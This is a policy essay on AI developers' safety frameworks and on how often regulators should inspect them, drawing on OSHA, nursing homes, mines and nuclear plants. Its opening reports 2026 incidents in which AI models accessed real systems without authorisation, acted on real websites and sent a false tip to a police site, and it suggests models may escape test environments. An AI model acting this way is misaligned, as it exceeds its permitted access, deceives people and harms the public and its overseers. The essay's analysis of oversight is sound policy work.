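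On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In October the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported more cases, in which models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including government sites. In July one model had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune (October 2026).

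In these cases, the developer or the victim detected the problem, and the developer chose what to publish. An exception is an incident in May involving a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed when Reuters linked the company to it. The known incidents are a poor basis for ranking companies, because a company that searches its old records thoroughly will have more to disclose than one that doesn't.

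### Delays, redlines and invited evaluators

Developers have also made sacrifices for safety that no inspector required. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to the public because of its hacking abilities. It published a 244-page report on the model and let selected companies use the model to strengthen their defences, as *The Deferral Trap* describes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said the company had held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

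OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The delay came just after the Hugging Face incident, when state officials and the press were paying close attention, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do unobserved.

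In November Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Derek Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also held back some releases while it improved its misuse filters, and limited its staff's use of one model.

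These delays were probably expensive, but outsiders can't easily tell how expensive. A company that withholds a model from customers can still benefit from it. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff were using heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A six-week pause is also short if a company is speeding up overall. An outside group estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

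Anthropic has also made itself easier to check. It published redlines for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3, the largest. Zhu examined one redlined revision in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the changelog and version notes disclosed only three. The company has also let in embedded evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Amodei has conceded that the company's own reports can't replace these evaluators, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

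There is some evidence that such examples spread to other companies, as Amodei predicts in his "Race to the Top" argument. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and some companies later introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then made frameworks compulsory.

Other practices have not spread. Anthropic was still the only developer publishing redlines when Zhu collected the documents, three years after its first framework. Weaker terms may also spread between companies. OpenAI added its exception for competitors' behaviour in April 2025, Google DeepMind added a similar one that September, and Anthropic made its promise to delay depend on its lead in February 2026. This sequence doesn't prove that the companies copied each other, but Stelling and colleagues warned that if each measures its duties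 against what the others do, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them. The race also works only for practices that customers and job candidates can see, a limit that also applied to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

### Why a company might loosen its framework

A company may weaken a commitment because it has learned that the commitment was badly designed, not because it cares less about safety. This is plausible for many early commitments, since companies wrote their first frameworks before they had much experience testing for these dangers. Anthropic's account of its ambiguous biology tests is detailed and fits independent researchers' view that evaluations are hard to build. But if learning were the main cause, companies would presumably have found more commitments that were too weak. They strengthened only 76 commitments while weakening or removing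 230. Learning also doesn't readily explain why OpenAI stopped promising outside access, since OpenAI gave no reason.

Competition better explains the changes to the most expensive promises, which were about pausing and withholding models. Anthropic's executive said so, and the exceptions that depend on competitors' behaviour only make sense if companies fear falling behind. A company may exaggerate this pressure to excuse something it wanted to do anyway, but the pressure is real enough that Amodei has asked for laws that would bind his competitors too.

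Once California could fine a company for breaking its own framework, legal caution became a possible motive for weakening commitments. A lawyer would prefer "may" to "will" and keep ambitious promises out of any document the state can enforce. Similarly, Microsoft went from reviewing its framework every six months to reviewing it at least every twelve, explaining that it was aligning with regulatory obligations. The EU's code of practice requires a review at least every twelve months, so the legal minimum seems to have become the company's standard. When Anthropic rewrote its main policy, it moved its promises about security audits, in a weaker form, to a separate compliance document for its legal duties.

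However, the timing doesn't support legal caution as the main cause. In versions published before SB 53 took effect, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in later versions. Companies could have weakened commitments early because they anticipated the law, but Anthropic first softened its pause commitment in October 2024, weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter bill.

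The remaining possibility is erosion, in which a company gradually drops inconvenient promises because nobody makes it keep them. xAI's unexplained revisions and OpenAI's silence about outside access fit this explanation best. Google DeepMind's tightening in 2026 and Meta's many additions don't fit it. Erosion is also hard to separate from competition, because a promise usually becomes inconvenient when a rival is gaining ground. Judging by the published record, competition seems to have done the most to weaken the most demanding commitments, while learning and erosion each explain some of the rest.

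### No inspected developer to compare with

None of this shows how much the lack of inspection contributed, because there are no inspected AI developers to compare with the others. The developers also differ in size, wealth and how close they are to the frontier, and only seven have revised their frameworks.

It is hard to tell whether a lack of inspections weakened the frameworks, because too much else changed over the same three years. Models became far more capable, which made the promised tests harder and the promised delays more expensive. The political climate in Washington shifted, and several companies prepared to sell shares to the public. Any of these changes could have weakened the frameworks even if regulators had been inspecting. The new laws don't allow a clean comparison either, because they applied to most of the large developers at about the same time and, until August 2026,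 required little more than publishing documents.

There is also no baseline for judging whether the companies now test models more or less thoroughly, because nobody outside them recorded how thoroughly they tested in 2023. The 2026 incidents might reflect declining care, but it is equally possible that models had become able to escape from test environments that were never very secure.

Inspection also could have prevented only some of the changes. An inspector who checks a developer against its own framework can find that it skipped a promised test. But developers are usually allowed to remove promises from their frameworks, and if one does so before skipping the test, the inspector has no violation to report.

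## How much inspection the evidence supports

No government has yet inspected an AI developer the way OSHA inspects a factory, so any estimate of how much inspection developers need has to be based on evidence from other industries. Some of that evidence applies to AI developers better than the rest.

### What transfers from factories

Of the lessons from other industries, those about how people behave apply best to AI companies. The lapses at the coal plants and Boar's Head, and the false audits in Gujarat, had little to do with the particular industries, and engineers under pressure to launch an AI model probably respond to similar incentives.

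American workplace inspectors are responsible for about 12 million workplaces, so OSHA can visit only a tiny fraction of them. Only twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025, few enough that a regulator could keep someone at each one all year. But with only twelve companies, researchers can't learn much from choosing at random which ones to inspect.

AI products also change faster than factory equipment. A power press works much the same way from one year to the next, so last year's inspection is still informative. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an auditor's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. (Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing,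 but this point is hard to dispute.)

OSHA can also rank workplaces by their injuries, but AI developers have no comparable injury rate. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem because reactor accidents are too rare to be a useful measure, so they count accident precursors, such as the failure of important safety equipment or a loss of outside power. Incidents in which models escape from test environments could serve the same purpose for AI, if someone other than the developers counted them.

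AI developers have few safeguards that, like a machine guard, stay in place once installed. Their safety processes consist mostly of staff time, which a manager can cut within a day.

### Nursing homes between inspections

American nursing homes are a better guide than factories to safety processes that consist of staff time. They report each employee's daily hours from payroll records, so researchers can track staffing between inspections. Federal rules require an inspection at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. The inspections are unannounced, but homes can tell roughly when one is due.

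In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) combined staffing levels with the use of restraints and antipsychotic drugs into a single measure of effort. Effort jumped in the week of an inspection. For about 20 weeks afterwards, while inspectors might return to check that the home had fixed its problems, effort fell but stayed somewhat high. It then stayed flat until about week 35, when the next inspection became likely and effort rose again.

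Patients were slightly more likely to survive when effort was high. Their expected survival, judged from their condition on arrival, did not change over the cycle, so the difference was not due to homes admitting healthier people at those times.

Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes increased staffing during an inspection, but staffing returned to its usual level, or slightly below, the day after the inspection ended. On the peak day, nurses at the average home worked 10.2 more hours in total and nurse assistants 6.6 more. Homes also admitted 9% fewer patients that day, which left more staff for each resident.

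Some changes lasted longer. When inspectors cited a home for a particular problem, care in that area sometimes improved within a quarter or two and stayed better. Citations had little effect where the standard seemed less precise and the fines were lower. The "may consider" clauses in many AI frameworks are similarly imprecise.

Gandhi and colleagues also modeled how homes choose their effort and used the model to simulate other inspection policies. The threat of inspection currently saves an estimated 886 lives a year. Raising the number of inspections by 25% would save 25% more lives, so returns do not seem to diminish much at around one visit a year. Keeping the same number of inspections but making the dates unpredictable would save 10% more lives, while inspecting on fixed dates would save 12.9% fewer. The estimate of 886 lives is less certain than the comparisons between schedules,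 because it depends on predicting how homes would behave with no inspections at all, which none of them has experienced.

Long gaps between inspections also seem to lower quality. Wilson Lin, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu and Susan Feng Lu found a measurable decline in quality when inspections ran past the 15-month limit, and the decline was especially large after 24 months (quoted in Long Term Care Community Coalition, *Senior Care Policy Brief*, 2025).

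These results favour random inspection dates, and so does some recent theory. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, by Ball and Knoepfle, finds that predictable inspections are better if effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are better if it mainly prevents breakdowns. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is preventive work. Random dates make a regulator's information a little staler, but in the nursing home simulations the regulator lost only 2.7% of the information it would otherwise have had.

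### Turning a half-life into an interval

Suppose an inspection improves a safety routine, and the improvement then halves every *h* years until the next visit restores it. If visits come every *T* years, the average share of the improvement in place is:

(1 − 2^(−T/h)) ÷ (T × ln 2 ÷ h)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. With a one-year half-life and yearly visits, the improvement falls from 100% to 50% between visits, and the formula gives 0.5 ÷ 0.693, an average of 72%. Other combinations give these averages:

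| Half-life | Visits every three months | Every year | Every two years | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 42% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| Six months | 85% | 54% | 34% | 14% |
| One year | 92% | 72% | 54% | 28% |
| Two years | 96% | 85% | 72% | 48% |
| Five years | 98% | 93% | 87% | 72% |

The average depends only on the ratio of the inspection interval to the half-life, so inspecting once per half-life always keeps it at 72%. Extra visits bring diminishing returns. With a one-year half-life, going from a visit every five years to one every year adds less than one visit a year and raises the average by 44 percentage points. Going from yearly to quarterly visits adds three visits a year and raises the average by only 20 points.

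It is hard to know which row of the table applies. The workplace studies suggest half-lives from about a year to more than five, but some of the lasting improvement probably came from equipment. Staff effort in nursing homes fell back within about 20 weeks, which suggests a half-life of a couple of months at most. A process with no follow-up may decay even faster, since the homes probably kept up some of their effort because inspectors might return. If AI safety tests decay as fast as staff effort in nursing homes, yearly inspections would preserve less than a quarter of the improvement.

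The formula assumes a smooth exponential decline. The nursing homes don't quite fit this pattern because their effort rose again before the next inspection, and the relapses at factories that OSHA had cited don't quite fit it because they levelled off after a few years. The formula also leaves out the fear of being inspected and assumes that the tenth visit is as useful as the first. It can help rule out intervals that are much too long, but it can't distinguish between, say, ten months and fourteen.

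An average is also the wrong measure for some dangers. A factory that keeps an average of 72% of an improvement over the year prevents roughly 72% of the injuries that the full improvement would have prevented. But a single badly tested release could do most of the damage an AI developer causes, so the low point just before the next audit matters more than the average. With a one-year half-life, half the improvement is gone after one year without an audit, and 97% after five. A developer with a fixed audit date could unintentionally release its most dangerous model the week before the audit, when its safety processes are weakest. Inspecting whenever a major model is nearly ready is a simpler way to prevent this than adding more yearly audits.

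### Workplaces, mines and reactors

Existing inspection rates vary enormously. The last column of this table applies the formula with a one-year half-life:

| Where | Interval between inspections | Average improvement retained |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces under federal OSHA | 191 years, if inspectors visited each one in turn | Less than 1% |
| Nursing homes | About a year | 72% |
| Surface mines | Six months | 85% |
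| Underground mines | Three months | 92% |
| Nuclear power plants | None, since inspectors are based there | Close to 100% |

The figure of one inspection per workplace every 191 years comes from a 2026 report by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, covered in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. In 1991 the interval was 84 years. Unions want more inspectors, but the figure is simple division, and it is so large that its precision hardly matters. Even if the effect of each visit had a five-year half-life, the average effect over 191 years would be about 4% of the initial effect. OSHA's direct effect on the typical workplace is therefore close to nothing. The agency has to rely on choosing dangerous workplaces well and on employers hearing about penalties elsewhere.

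Mines get far more inspection. According to MSHA's *Mine Inspections*, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must inspect every underground mine four times a year and every surface mine twice, and it inspects mines with a lot of explosive or toxic gas more often. The law, available on GovInfo, requires inspectors to cover each mine "in its entirety" and forbids advance notice of these inspections.

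There is little good evidence about whether this rate works. In 2008 MSHA announced that it had completed every required inspection at more than 14,800 mines over the previous year, EHS Today reported. Its acting head said that miners were safer as a result, but the agency was assessing its own programme. Every underground mine has the same legal minimum, so researchers have no less-inspected mines for comparison. Comparing industries doesn't help, since mining would be more dangerous than office work however often inspectors came.

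The explosion that killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in April 2010 shows how a firm can defeat frequent inspections. Federal investigators concluded that the company had warned crews underground when inspectors arrived, and had kept hazards out of the official safety record while noting them in its own production reports. Four inspections a year and a ban on advance notice did not help much, because managers could warn crews before an inspector got underground.

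A legal minimum also doesn't guarantee that inspections happen. In 2023 the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that MSHA had neither completed all its mandatory inspections nor reported them accurately. The AFL-CIO now says the agency has too few inspectors to meet the requirement, according to El Semanario (2026).

Nuclear plants are the most closely inspected of the three. At least two NRC inspectors work full-time at each plant, and specialists visit from regional offices. The basic inspection programme took 2,012 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). That is about one person's working year, and plants with problems get more inspection.

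Between 2000 and 2024, the annual number of accident precursors fell by about 60%. Sudden reactor shutdowns roughly halved, despite a slight recent rise. Inspection hours fell by only 7% over that time, so close inspection is at least compatible with a large improvement in safety. But plants also upgraded their equipment and maintenance, and every plant had inspectors throughout. NRC staff acknowledge that they can't calculate exactly how many hours of inspection a plant needs.

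They nevertheless recommended a large cut, and the commission approved it in March 2026. NRC (2026) announced that the cut, together with earlier and planned changes, reduces the basic inspection hours by 38%. That leaves about 1,250 hours a year at a typical site. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gives a similar figure of over 1,200 in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*. Both resident inspectors will stay. In April the commission also voted to run security inspections with about half the previous resources, according to the NRC. It is too early to know whether safety will suffer.

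The inspection rates for mines and reactors are political judgments about industries where one failure can kill many people, and no one has measured whether they are the right rates. Still, legislators facing such dangers chose several visits a year or a permanent presence, and the NRC kept its inspectors on site even while looking for inspection hours to cut.

### What fines need from inspectors

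The simple rule for expected penalties gives a rough idea of how likely detection has to be before a fine deters an AI developer.

If a thorough round of tests costs a developer $10 million, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation can't deter the developer from skipping the tests unless officials prove more than ten violations.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. That fine would deter the company from breaking the rules to save $50 million if the chance of receiving it exceeded about 3.3%.

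However, the EU may fine companies far less than the maximum, and an early launch may be worth much more than the cost of the tests. A company with a $50 billion turnover takes in about $4.2 billion a month. If launching a month early raised that month's sales by a tenth, it would gain roughly $400 million before costs. These figures make a big difference to the result:

| Gain from skipping the tests | Size of the fine | Chance of the fine needed to deter it |
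|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| $10 million | $1.5 billion | 0.7% |
| $50 million | $1.5 billion | 3.3% |
| $50 million | $150 million | 33% |
| $400 million | $1.5 billion | 27% |
| $400 million | $150 million | No chance is high enough |

The chance of being caught depends on the inspectors. If a yearly audit re-checks a random fifth of a developer's test rounds and recognises a skimped one half the time, a developer that skimps on one round has a 10% chance of being caught. That is enough to deter skimping on a $50 million round if the developer would always be fined the maximum, but not if the fine is a tenth of the maximum or if regulators leave most violations unpunished. An evaluator who watches every round could raise the chance of detection to nearly 100%.

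Delaying a release would work better than a small fine. A meat plant can't sell its products without USDA's mark of inspection, and a law could similarly stop a developer from releasing a major model until an evaluator confirms that the promised tests took place. A developer that skipped a test would then have to run it and would lose its head start. The penalty would also be larger for more valuable models, because each week of delay would cost their developers more.

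Such a rule could use short delays for ordinary failures, the middle step that USDA lacked at Boar's Head. The evaluator would only have to confirm that the tests happened as promised, not certify that the model was safe. Confirming this should take days rather than months if she had watched the tests.

### A possible schedule for AI developers

Nobody has tested an inspection schedule on AI developers, so the following ranges are an inference from other industries:

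- continuous access for evaluators to any tests that affect whether the company uses or releases a major model;
- a full audit of the company's safety process every six to twelve months;
- two to six unannounced checks a year, on random dates;
- an extra review for each major new model, and after any serious incident or any significant weakening of the framework.

Continuous access is the most demanding of these, and the evidence for it is indirect. Testing is mostly staff work, and staff effort in nursing homes faded within months. An auditor who arrives after a test also has to rely on the staff's records, which were misleading at Upper Big Branch.

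Brundage and colleagues propose checking the parts of a company that change slowly, such as who can stop a release and how staff raise concerns, once or twice a year. They would review training runs, releases and incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day. This is close to the schedule above, but they based it on how fast each part of a company changes rather than how fast the effect of an inspection fades.

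The depth of an audit matters at least as much as its frequency. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing a model and reading what the company gives them, and largely take its word for the rest. Such an audit can find a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests, but not a gap between the company's documents and its practice. At the next level, auditors spend months at the company, repeating a sample of its tests, reading the records of release decisions and interviewing staff in several departments. This allows them to detect sloppy work and results the company picked because they looked good.

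Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level of inspection for frontier AI in general and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. But the lowest level is nearly useless for detecting decay in safety processes, no matter how often inspections happen, because a developer could spend one afternoon on a test that should take three weeks and still pass every quarter.

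Unannounced checks address the lull that follows a predictable visit. If they come at random four times a year on average, a developer has a 37% chance of going three months without one and a 14% chance of going six months, but it can't predict how long a gap will last. The regular audit limits how long it can go without any inspection. A separate team should carry out the unannounced checks so that it can also repeat some of the embedded evaluators' work, as the engineering colleges did with auditors' readings in Gujarat. The team would also need immediate access to computer records, or a company could use the delay as the mine's managers did while inspectors were travelling underground.

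### About a hundred inspectors

This schedule would need few people by the standards of other regulators. The estimate below covers five developers that release major models often and seven that release them less often. It assumes each person works 44 weeks a year.

| Task | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six at each of the five busiest developers, two at each of the rest | 44 |
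| Full audits | Six people for three months a year at each developer | 18 |
| Reviews of major models | Four people for three weeks, 34 times a year | 9 |
| Unannounced checks | Three people for a week, four times a year at each developer | 3 |
| Management, security and legal support | A third more | 25 |
| **Total** | | **About 100** |

Every assumption here is debatable. A lean version, with two evaluators at each developer (the same number as at a nuclear plant) and a shorter yearly audit, would need about 50 people. Doubling the evaluators at the five busiest developers and auditing every developer twice a year would take about 160. The EU's unit of 36, which also has other work, is too small even for the lean version.

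A hundred people is about a sixth of the number of inspectors at federal OSHA. At $500,000 each per year, they would cost $50 million, or about $4 million per developer. Brundage and colleagues, who stress that their figures are very uncertain, estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at their lowest level, at least $1 million at the next, and several million dollars a year for continuous access.

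Qualified inspectors will be harder to find than the money to pay them, especially if several governments want their own. The EU, California and the US federal government could each try to hire a hundred people from the same small pool, and a developer might then have three teams watching the same test. Governments could avoid this by sharing one team's findings, although each would have to trust inspectors it didn't choose.

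### The case for less inspection

The NRC has more experience with permanent inspectors than almost any other regulator, so its reasons for cutting inspection hours deserve attention. According to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, some procedures took a lot of time and found very little. Plants had built strong safety routines of their own, and the commission concluded it could rely on these more. It will also inspect remotely when documents and interviews are enough.

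However, an inspection may find nothing because nothing is wrong, or because people do the work properly when they know someone will look. The number of findings at nuclear plants also depends on how much regulators inspect. Minor findings reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again as inspections recovered. The NRC therefore relied more on accident precursors, for which it had 25 years of records. AI regulators have no comparable record to justify inspecting less.

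A second argument for less inspection is that its effects may last. If OSHA's lottery is a better guide than nursing homes and the effects have a half-life of about five years, an audit every two years would preserve 87% of the benefit. Embedded evaluators would then add little except at releases. The effects could last this long for some parts of a developer's safety process, such as secure computers and automated monitoring tools, which stay in place like a machine guard. They are less likely to last for the tests themselves.

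More inspection can also achieve very little. Doubling government inspections in Gujarat barely raised compliance, and daily inspections at Boar's Head didn't prevent its safety failures. A government that could afford only one reform should probably stop developers from choosing their own auditors and make sure bad reports have consequences, rather than pay for more visits.

Inspection has drawbacks beyond the salaries. A hundred experts who spend the year checking whether companies ran their tests can't spend that time designing better ones, and today's tests are not very good. Regular inspection might also discourage companies from replacing a weak test that inspectors know how to check. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

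These arguments support a small number of inspectors, concentrated on the few developers with the most capable models. A yearly audit and an occasional surprise check could be enough for a company whose best model is a year or two behind the frontier. They don't support waiting for proof that inspection works, because nobody can find out how well developers follow their frameworks without inspecting them.

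Starting with close inspection and reducing it later also makes sense. An agency that begins with evaluators on site can learn which checks never turn up problems and drop them, as the NRC is now trying to do, while an agency that begins with document requests won't know what it is missing. The best order is to cut audits of slow-changing matters first and checks on pre-release tests last.

The prospect of lighter scrutiny could give developers another reason to work carefully, as it does in Harrington's model. A developer with two or three clean years might move from yearly audits to one every two years, and return to yearly audits after a serious violation. That return should be automatic, which it was not in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs.
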